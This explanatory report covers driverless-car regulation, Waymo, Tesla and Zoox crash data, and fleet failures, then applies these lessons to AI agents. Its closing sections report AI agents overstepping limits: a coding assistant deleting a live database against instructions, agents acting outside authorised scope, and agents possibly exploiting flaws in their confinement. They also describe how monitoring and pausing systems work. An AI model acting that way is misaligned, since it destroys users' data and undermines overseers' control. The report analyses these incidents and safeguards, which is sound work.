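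A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives member countries six months from 30 July to object to the regulation, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect within about a month. Objections from more than a fifth of the member countries would block it. The United States isn't part of that agreement but takes part in a parallel one, whose technical regulation GlobalAutoRegs summarises in *ADS* (2026). That regulation also calls for a safety case, but it would bind no one unless the United States incorporated it into law.

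Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself, and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for that driving. The company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds relevant information. This matters because a developer holds most of the evidence that could undermine its own safety case. In 2025, the government planned to permit pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

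Aviation authorities require the most evidence before release. Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, developers trace each requirement through the design to the code and tests, and trace the code back to the requirements. For critical software, they also show that the tests exercised every branch of the program.

A trained network formally satisfies that rule too easily, because its code mostly multiplies and adds, with so few branches that a single input can run nearly all of it. The network's behaviour comes from its trained numbers, none of which individually corresponds to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has therefore proposed adding a second cycle of checks for data, training and the trained model. Christensen and colleagues explain that applicants would have to quantify how well results carry over to new inputs and show stable behaviour throughout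 the operating domain. Proposals like this could eventually lead to the approval of trained networks for critical functions such as collision avoidance.

### Does waiting cost more lives than it saves?

In a passage that Schneier quotes from a 2025 New York Times essay, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin compares driverless cars to a drug that works so well that doctors end the trial early, because it would be unethical to keep giving patients a placebo. More than 39,000 people had died on American roads in the year before the essay. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled many possible futures and found that releasing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers nearly always saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer, sometimes hundreds of thousands more.

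Koopman disagrees, arguing that a better average safety record isn't enough if the cars drive negligently or shift harm onto vulnerable people. He also argues that companies claim lower death rates before they have the data to support them.

The case for early release assumes that someone can tell when the cars are safer. Nobody could apply a 10% rule before release by counting deaths, because detecting even a 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles of driving. Slotkin's argument is better supported because it relies on Waymo's strong record on injuries. That record supports putting more Waymo cars on the kinds of streets they already drive, but not releasing a newcomer's cars.

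The argument also assumes that delay does great harm. Waymo's 4,488 vehicles each drive about 670 miles a week, which adds up to 156 million miles a year. Human drivers would cause about two deaths over that distance, so even if the cars never killed anyone, taking the whole fleet off the road for a year would lead to about two more deaths, along with some 120 reported injuries. The much larger estimates of harm from delay depend on the fleet growing.

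A model much simpler than RAND's shows how. Suppose that driverless cars' share of all driving rises by two percentage points a year after release, that the cars improve steadily for ten years, and that without them human drivers would cause 39,000 deaths a year.

| Policy | Deaths prevented in 20 years |
|---|---|
| Release now at 10% safer, rising to 90% safer | 137,000 |
| Release now at 50% more dangerous, rising to 90% safer | 129,000 |
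| Release in ten years at 90% safer | 39,000 |
| Release in ten years at 90% safer, then spread twice as fast | 77,000 |

In this model, the cars' safety at release hardly matters because nearly all the benefit comes from starting the growth ten years sooner. Approval would therefore be justified even for cars that are 50% more dangerous than human drivers. Those cars would cause about 800 extra deaths in their first three years, and cities seem unlikely to keep allowing them. Uber's fatal crash and California's 2023 suspension of Cruise each led to a long halt in the company's driverless work. Another assumption in the model is that an early release leads to safer cars ten years later, although small trials and simulation could bring some of the same improvement.

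Koopman's point about who bears the risk is easier to see with numbers. Imagine a city where 60 people in cars and 40 pedestrians and cyclists die each year. Driverless cars cut the first figure to 20 but raise the second to 50. Total deaths fall by 30%, yet pedestrians and cyclists, who gain least from the rides, are 25% more likely to die. They haven't agreed to this added risk, but they never agreed to share the street with drunk drivers either, so lack of consent can't rule out driverless cars altogether. There is still good reason to check the results for children, road crews and cyclists separately, since the average can improve while the risk to any of these groups rises.

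A co-author of the book *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, whom Schneier also quotes, uses the comparison with medicine against driverless cars, saying that regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths. This is mistaken, because some patients usually die in trials and what matters is whether more die with the drug than without it. But Slotkin's version is flawed too. Researchers get patients' consent, assign them at random, keep the drug the same throughout, and have an independent board apply rules for stopping early, whereas Waymo chooses its roads and weather, changes its software and publishes its own comparisons.

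The sensible policy is to tie the size of a fleet to the evidence that it is safe, because safety cannot be proved before release and releasing cars on a company's promise is reckless. If a hidden flaw made cars ten times as deadly as human drivers, 100 of them would kill about 0.4 people a year on average, while a fleet of Waymo's size would kill about 19. If the cars turn out to be safe, starting with a small fleet gives up very little benefit. But limiting a company to 100 cars after hundreds of millions of miles with a good safety record would mostly allow injuries that a larger fleet would have prevented.

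### How much delay has regulation caused?

If rules were the main obstacle, driverless taxis should have arrived first where there were few rules. Arizona, which required little of companies beyond notice and assurances that their cars complied with the law, did get the first public service, in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo didn't get permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. California's permits delayed it by at most those three years, and the city's streets, which are harder to drive, may account for part of the gap.

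A 2017 Texas law allowed driverless cars and stopped cities from making their own rules, but for most of a decade companies had no product ready to use there. Waiting for legal permission therefore doesn't explain the delay in Texas. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in mid-2022 and reached Austin only at the end of that year. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024 and started its Austin service in March 2025. Texas has since become one of the largest markets, with 1,507 Tesla and 1,321 Waymo vehicles registered in November, by Teslarati's count, though not all of them carry riders.

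Washington DC is the clearest case of the law delaying deployment. It allows tests only with a safety driver, and Waymo has tested there for two years. A bill before the city council would allow robotaxis by 2028, capped at 800 vehicles across all companies (Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026)). Waymo had hoped to launch in 2026, so the law may delay its launch there by about two years.

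A comparison between states can't detect the effect of federal rules, which apply in all of them. One such rule required warning markers on the road around a stopped truck, which in practice meant having a person on board to place them. This was a real burden on companies that wanted to expand, but not the de facto ban on driverless trucks that Reason (2026) called it, since driverless freight began between Dallas and Houston in 2025 while the rule was in force. In autumn 2026, regulators allowed flashing beacons on the cab instead, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. General Motors fared worse with the Origin, a taxi without a steering wheel. It applied for an exemption in 2022 and still had no decision when it shelved the vehicle in 2024. Companies could avoid that delay by using ordinary cars, as Waymo did.

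Rules therefore explain little of why the forecasts for 2020 failed. Even in Arizona and Texas, where hardly any rules restricted them, large services took until the mid-2020s. These comparisons are rough, because companies also choose cities for their weather, demand and street layout. Since about 2023, when Waymo had a service it could copy from city to city, local law has probably delayed it by between several months and a few years in some places. Waiting for the same permit wouldn't have delayed a less capable company, because its cars weren't ready.

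## Running the system: crash records and failures in service

Once thousands of driverless cars are carrying passengers, people can judge the cars' safety from their record as well as from argument. Crash rates show how the cars perform on average, but they show much less about failures that hurt nobody, and such failures led to many of the recalls and restrictions of 2026.

### The fleets at the end of 2026

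| Operator | Vehicles | Service | Staff on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,488 | More than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 US markets | None |
| Tesla, Texas | 1,507 registered, 773 of them Cybercabs | Commercial rides, including in Austin | None in Cybercabs; a monitor in some other cars |
| Tesla, California | Not published | Bay Area, from San Jose to Berkeley | Safety driver |
| Zoox | About 100 | Fixed stops in Las Vegas; limited free rides in San Francisco | None |

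Waymo's total comes from its November recalls. Tesla's comes from state registrations, which may include cars that aren't carrying riders. Understanding Robots, the source of the Zoox figure, reports that in April Tesla had only about 25 cars in Texas running without a human monitor. The current number, beyond the Cybercabs, isn't public. In China, Baidu said in late 2025 that it was providing more than 250,000 driverless rides a week, and Pony.ai and WeRide run smaller services.

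Waymo has grown tenfold since May 2024, when it sold about 50,000 rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It is still well short of its co-chief executive's October 2025 forecast of a million rides a week by the end of 2026, which *Automated Ride Hailing* (Young, Duvall and Lott, 2025) reports.

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver between the end of March and the end of June, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That is nearly 4 million miles a week, or roughly 1,000 per car. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates of over 1,200 cars in the Bay Area and over 900 in Los Angeles, together more than half the fleet, compared with a few dozen in Denver.

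### An independent comparison with human drivers

The best independent evidence comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes if automation was on at any point within 30 seconds of the crash. The study compares the reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

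Companies had to report even scrapes that drivers often keep to themselves, so the researchers read the accounts of 736 incidents and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They ignored damage to expensive sensors and the attention that a company's name on the door attracts. They answered yes or maybe for 159 incidents, and 64 of these were Waymo cars with no driver, which had covered about 50 million miles:

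64 ÷ 50 = 1.28 crashes per million miles

Human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. (The "roughly 65 percent" in Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* isn't the study's figure.)

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
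| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Two crashes are too few to conclude anything about Austin. The mix of cities hardly affects the total, since weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove still gives a 67% reduction.

The main weakness is the researchers' judgement of what people would report. Their percentages imply that police played some part in about 180 of the 736 incidents, more than the 159 they counted. Raising Waymo's rate in the same proportion would still leave it 64% below the human rate.

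Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle in two of the 64 crashes, a rate 91% lower than that of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found the same pattern by comparing the mix of crash types in the federal reports with the mix in a national sample of human crashes. This method doesn't need mileage, so it can include every company. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. The share of crashes in which one car turned across another's path was less than half the share among human drivers.

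Companies write these crash accounts themselves, which affects how readers interpret them. When Jang used a language model to read the accounts, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. People who read the same accounts may make the same mistake, so findings on who hit whom are more reliable when they are based on contact points, as Jang's ratio is.

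### Matching human drivers to Waymo's streets

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and reductions.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 |
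| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Injury in a rear-end collision | 169 | 88 |

These are reductions of 95% for serious crashes and 82% for all injury crashes. Rear-end collisions fell much less and now make up almost half of the remaining crashes. Waymo's peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. So the advantage has lasted while the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

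The "expected" column depends on how Waymo constructs its human driver. It makes three adjustments:

- **Road type.** It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars used, without freeways.
- **Place.** It gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is two. For a taxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown, the matching human figure is five.
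- **Under-reporting.** NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

The table gives Teoh and colleagues' figures for human drivers, in injury crashes per million miles. They show how much each adjustment affects the rate.

| City | IIHS figure | After correction for under-reporting | Waymo's benchmark |
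|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes explains nearly all the difference between Waymo's benchmark and the IIHS figure. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times the corrected IIHS figure. Most of that gap probably comes from the adjustment for location, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including quiet suburbs, while Waymo's cars have done much of their driving in the dense city. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is lower than both figures, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark: 90% against Waymo's own and 64% against the corrected IIHS figure.

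A comparison with the national average would be even more misleading. Waymo's 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles look only slightly better than the 77 reported injuries over the same distance in Kalra and Paddock's national figures. But those figures include freeways and country roads, where drivers go farther between crashes, and they omit injuries the police didn't hear about.

Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say that comparing new, sensor-equipped cars with the average car mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims offer partial evidence against this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for all drivers, and 90% fewer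 than for drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference in claims.

Empty cars are a bigger complication. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang calculates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. Empty driving also adds traffic, so if a Waymo ride replaces a trip in a private car, the fair comparison is injuries per mile with a rider on board. With riders on about 52% of the miles, as in California last summer, Waymo's rate rises from 0.67 to 1.29, which is 66% below its benchmark instead of 82%. If the ride replaces one with Uber, whose drivers also cover many miles without a passenger, the rate over all miles is fairer.

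### Deaths

No Waymo car had a fatal crash in the roughly 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be expected to have about one in 50 million miles, so Waymo's record is only weak evidence that its cars are safer.

At the same rate, human drivers would have been involved in a fatal crash about six times over Waymo's 271 million miles. At least two people have died in crashes that included a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and was hit by another car, whose driver fled, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Waymo's total of three crashes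 with a serious injury or death before July 2026 means that at most one other crash was fatal, unless police reports are missing.

A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 6% of the time. The record therefore suggests that Waymo is safer but doesn't prove it. In both known fatal crashes, a human driver or rider hit the Waymo, but the human benchmark counts every vehicle in a fatal crash regardless of fault, so excluding these crashes would bias the comparison in Waymo's favour.

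### Tesla and Zoox

Neither Tesla nor Zoox publishes enough mileage data for a comparison like this. Engadget reports that Tesla's taxis had more accidents than human drivers during the launch in Austin. That may be true, but the result depends on what counts as an accident. In California, Waymo had 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter of 2026 by the state's definition, which includes any contact, and 1.28 by the IIHS method over its earlier miles. Compared with the human rate of 4.06, the first figure looks worse and the second much better. Early Tesla rides in Austin also had a monitor on board, who may have prevented some crashes.

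For Zoox, the IIHS researchers found 53 incidents between 2021 and 2024, ten of which might have been reported to police, but they could not calculate an incident rate without mileage data. Crash comparisons also omit harm to staff during testing. Engadget cites a TechCrunch investigation of workplace records that found dozens of injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox in 2025, often sprains and whiplash from sudden braking.

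### Cruise's response to a crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but hit her too, and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over, its usual response to a minor crash, dragging her about 20 feet.

Pulling over, normally a good fallback, did further harm here because the car's system had misinterpreted the collision. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would remain stopped after such a collision.

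Cruise might have recovered from the engineering error, but its staff did not tell California officials about the dragging when they met to discuss the crash. The state suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly for misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later admitted sending NHTSA a report that left out the dragging, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024. Regulators see only a small part of what a car's sensors record, so once they find that a company left out the worst part of one incident, they have reason to doubt its accounts of others.

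### Floods, smoke and people waving

In spring 2026, a Waymo car drove into floodwater it had already detected. In July, Zoox recalled more than a hundred vehicles, about as many as it owns, because their software failed to identify smoke. According to Engadget, one of the vehicles had driven into an active emergency.

Smoke is hard for autonomous cars to identify because steam from a manhole and exhaust on a cold morning also reflect laser light and blur camera images. A car that stopped for all of these would stop too often in winter to be useful. Engineers therefore train or program cars to drive through thin clouds, which is the wrong response to smoke from a burning building. Waymo could use weather forecasts to keep its cars off roads at risk of flooding, but nobody can forecast a house fire. The nearest equivalent would be for fire departments to send operators the location of each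 call, so that cars could avoid the street before their sensors detected smoke.

Ordinary human signals can be just as unfamiliar. The radio reporter Camila Domonoske describes in *Are robotaxis finally here?* (2026) how a Waymo she had called in Los Angeles stopped in the middle of an intersection and blocked a construction truck. A worker shouted and waved at the car to no effect, and it took about four minutes to move. Nobody was hurt, so the incident would not appear in any crash comparison, although blocking an ambulance for that long could lead to a death.

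### Faults that stop a whole fleet

In 2026, a system malfunction in Wuhan caused at least 100 robotaxis to stop in the middle of the road, Engadget reports. The San Francisco blackout had a similar effect on Waymo's cars, but in that case the cause was external to the system.

Cars that run the same software can all fail together, which human drivers rarely do. Suppose 200 drivers come to the same confusing junction and each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. About two of them will, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in 10,000. Now suppose that 200 cars run the same software, which has a 1% chance of containing a fault that this junction triggers. The average number of errors is still two, but there is a 99% chance that no car gets it wrong and a 1% chance that all 200 do. Real cars aren't quite this uniform, because each arrives at a slightly different angle and in different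 traffic, which is why some of Waymo's cars passed the same roadworks safely.

A flaw in how the software drives usually shows up in one car at a time, as each encounters the situation that triggers it. The operator can restrict the fleet after the first few errors, as Waymo did after the flood. A failure in something that all the cars use at the same moment affects them together, without those early errors as a warning. Examples include a server outage, a faulty map sent to every car overnight, and an expired security certificate.

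Stopping is also a much worse fallback for a fleet than for one car. Traffic can get round one stationary taxi, but 100 stationary taxis can block the routes that tow trucks and fire engines need. Each car should therefore be able to finish its trip, or at least reach a kerb, without any contact with the operator. The operator can also keep the previous software release running on part of the fleet, though engineers then have to test and maintain two versions.

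The same uniformity makes repair much easier. Owners don't bring in roughly a third of ordinary cars under recall, whereas Waymo sent its June freeway update to every affected car in about two weeks.

### From incident to repair

A typical repair begins with a report from a passenger, the police or the car's own records. The operator first narrows the operating domain, often within a day, to keep its cars away from the danger, and then looks for the cause. If it decides the cause is a safety defect, it must file a recall report within five working days under US law, stating the number of vehicles, the defect and the remedy. Engineers test the new software and send it to the cars. NHTSA can open a further inquiry if incidents continue, as it did over school buses.

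Cars don't have to be brought in for such a recall, so some companies and owners object to the word. But the filing is useful even if the software is already fixed, because it puts the fault on public record and makes the company answerable for the remedy. The number of vehicles recalled is a poor guide to the danger, because the vehicles run identical software and a recall usually covers the whole fleet, whether the fault has appeared once or 50 times.

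Crash reports are an unreliable trigger for this process. Waymo's recall report lists six cars that drove into a closed construction zone in Phoenix in April 2026. The cars hit nothing, so there was no crash to report, and Tucson.com found no Waymo incidents at the city's freeway construction sites in the federal crash data.

The federal files are also awkward to use. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents by hand, and companies had redacted parts of nearly every account. The researchers want NHTSA to require monthly mileage from every operator and to record crashes in the format it uses for human drivers. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Infobae quotes his warning that current data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion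 continuously.

### What each ride costs

Operators don't publish their full costs, so the costs below are invented to give a rough model of which ones matter. Waymo's fleet of about 4,000 cars provides 500,000 rides a week, or about 6,500 rides per car per year.

| Yearly cost of one car | Amount |
|---|---|
| Vehicle and sensors ($100,000 over five years) | $20,000 |
| Depot: charging, cleaning, parking, repairs | $20,000 |
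| Insurance | $5,000 |
| Remote helpers, customer support, roadside crews | $5,000 |
| Total | $50,000, or $7.70 per ride |

A human driver who earns $25 an hour and completes two rides an hour costs $12.50 per ride, not counting the car. On these figures the driverless taxi is cheaper to run. But the company also has to pay for engineers, safety work, and mapping each new area and keeping the map current. If that comes to $1 billion a year, it adds $38 to each ride with a fleet of 4,000 cars and $7.70 with 20,000. This would explain why Waymo wants to grow so quickly. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company has arranged $5 billion in debt to pay for expansion.

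Remote help is a small part of the cost. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that remote staff helped a car during 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter, about four for every 100 rides. If each stop took two minutes of staff time, an average of between two and three people would have been busy at any moment.

Empty driving costs far more. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider on board, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. At the earlier share, the same total mileage would include 13% more passenger miles. He suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that the freeway pause may have left them badly placed. A larger territory could keep the share high, since cars drive further between riders when customers are spread out. In October,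 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

### Does cost or safety limit growth?

A shortage of cars did not hold Waymo back in California last summer. If it had, the cars should have been carrying passengers more of the time, but in the third quarter they drove 18% more miles than in the second and gave 3% fewer rides.

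Safety problems were probably part of it. Hubbard estimates that rides in California fell from about 315,000 a week in June to 288,000 in July and August, while Waymo's cars were mostly off the freeways, and rose to 357,000 in September after they returned. The timing is consistent with this, though summer holidays and the larger service area could also have contributed. The November freeway ban threatens Waymo's business in California, which provides well over half of its rides. Some other big cities still keep Waymo out, and Infobae reports that their officials cite blocked traffic and lost jobs.

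Money and manufacturing matter more for the longer-term plan. Stumpf relays a report that Waymo aimed to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Waymo's recalls at the end of November covered 4,488 cars, so it would have to add about 3,500 in a month to meet the first target.

Waymo's growth on city streets depends on building cars and filling them with riders, and its average crash rate no longer seems to limit it. Particular failures, such as those involving closed lanes and blocked junctions, determine which roads and cities it can add. Tesla can build cars faster than any of its competitors, but its safety record is still too limited to show how many of them should be on the road without a driver.

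## Applying the same steps to software agents

Software agents built on language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, entered wide use within a few years, although they fail far more often than driverless cars. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had about one crash serious enough to report to the police per 780,000 miles. A software agent can still be worth paying for if it fails one task in ten.

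### Cheap errors and human checks

The main reason is that most of an agent's errors cost little. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug can read the proposed change, run the tests and discard the change if it is wrong. Suppose the job takes 60 minutes by hand and checking the agent's attempt takes 10. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and the programmer does the job by hand after a failure, the average time in minutes is

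10 + (1 − p) × 60

At a 70% success rate, the average time falls to 28 minutes, and any success rate above one in six saves some time. Passengers can't use a self-driving taxi this way, because nobody can review a collision before it happens.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) says that this kind of review has allowed coding assistants to spread despite their imperfect reliability. It argues that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

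The saving depends on errors being visible and reversible. If the programmer overlooks one faulty change in ten, 3% of the jobs end with an unnoticed error. A misplaced button does little harm, but a deleted customer database may be impossible to recover. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Bainbridge's warning about plant operators also applies to reviewers, since people who rarely find errors tend to look less carefully.

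### How small errors add up

Long tasks give an agent many chances to go wrong. If every step has to succeed and the steps are independent, an agent with a 99% success rate per step completes 100 steps with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

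Real agents can do better because they can notice a failed test and try again. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, its effective success rate per step rises to 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps successfully rises from 37% to 90%. But it can repair only the errors it can detect. An agent that misreads the request at the third step may carry out the remaining 97 perfectly and still deliver the wrong thing.

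### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes on its own with 50% probability. Task length is the time a human professional needs, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for five hours. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) describes the time horizon as the amount of human labour a model can replace.

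The tasks come from software engineering, machine-learning research and short computer jobs. METR runs each model several times on each task, fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time each task takes a human, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

For Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in November 2025, METR (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, or 4 hours 49 minutes, on its older set of tasks. At 80% success, the horizon was only 27 minutes. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, the chance of completing a task of t minutes would be 0.5^(t/289), and the 80% horizon would be

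289 × ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 93 minutes

The measured figure is less than a third of that. The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for the model. An agent that always fails on one short task in five has an 80% horizon near zero, however well it does on the others. Faulty tasks that no model could pass would have the same effect.

These figures are also imprecise. The 289-minute estimate has a confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. On a newer, larger set of tasks, the estimate is 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. However, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in that set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the older set had just 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where most of the progress of 2025 took place. Still, the gap between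 27 and 289 minutes is large enough to take seriously. A company that wants to leave an agent unattended needs far more than 80% success, so the 50% horizon is a poor guide to how long a task it can safely assign.

### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks (GAIA) and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks (from τ-bench). They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time.

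| Property | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome | Low in every model; smaller models often matched or beat larger ones |
| Robustness | Whether rewording or a failed tool changes the outcome | Most models coped with failed tools; many still stumbled over rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches success | Better on average, but models improved at telling successes from failures only on the airline tasks |
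| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how badly | Fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds were the most common |

For each task, the researchers score consistency of outcome as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Suppose two agents both average 80%. One always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so it scores 1. The other succeeds 80% of the time on every task and scores 0.36. Users of the consistent agent can learn which jobs to keep for themselves. On any task, the inconsistent agent has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries but only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. A test that counts only the best of five tries therefore makes it look almost perfect.

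The score should be read alongside accuracy, because an agent that fails every time also gets 1. With only five runs, an agent that passed or failed at random with equal odds would average 0.2 instead of zero.

Stated confidence can mislead in a similar way. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the user decide which results to check.

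Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially while overall reliability improved only a little. The study covers two sets of tasks with one agent design for each, and it doesn't include later models such as GPT-6 Astra. Errors in a test can also make agents look less reliable than they are. Of the 50 original airline tasks, 24 contained mistakes, and removing them improved nearly every agent's scores for predictability and safety. Consistency did not reliably improve, so bad tests are less likely to explain the finding about consistency.

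An average can also hide the failures that matter most. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task as well as the result. For example, an agent might fix a bug correctly but leave a copy of the customer records on a public server, and a test of the final code would still count that run as a success.

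### Permissions as an operating domain

An agent's permissions can serve as its operating domain. A company might let a coding agent read the company's programs, change a copy and run tests, while denying it internet access, customer data and any deletion that a person hasn't approved. Separate software can enforce these limits, so the agent doesn't have to recognise them, whereas a driverless car has to recognise a closed lane to stay out of it. Stopping is usually safe because a paused agent doesn't block traffic as a stopped car can, though an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

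Permissions limit what an agent can do but don't define its task. An instruction such as "Tidy up this project" could lead to thousands of different sequences of actions, too many for any team to list in advance. Analysts can still use STPA to identify when a particular command, such as a deletion or a payment, would be unsafe. The limits also have to withstand the agent itself, because an agent that is good at finding software flaws may find one in the system that confines it. Agents acted outside their authorised scope often enough in 2026 that OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

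### Monitors that read the whole run

In July 2026, OpenAI paused internal access to a model designed for long tasks because pre-deployment tests had missed new kinds of failure. OpenAI added a monitor that follows the entire run and can pause it for the user to check. In replays of earlier misbehaviour, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low-severity. The replays used known failures, so they are weaker evidence of how well the safeguards catch new ones.

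OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a larger system for training and testing. Fast detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. It expects them to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

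A monitor needs several stages because dangerous runs are rare. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of a million harmless runs a day, it produces 1,000 false alarms. If another ten runs are dangerous and the detector catches them all, only about one alarm in 100 is real. A monitor that takes half an hour to respond is too slow to prevent a deletion or a payment, so permissions have to block irreversible actions in advance.

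### Tests without a human baseline

Testing looks easier for agents than for cars because a company can run 3,000 tasks at once. If an agent completes all of them without breaking a rule, the company can be about 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the agent breaks its rules less than once in 1,000 tasks.

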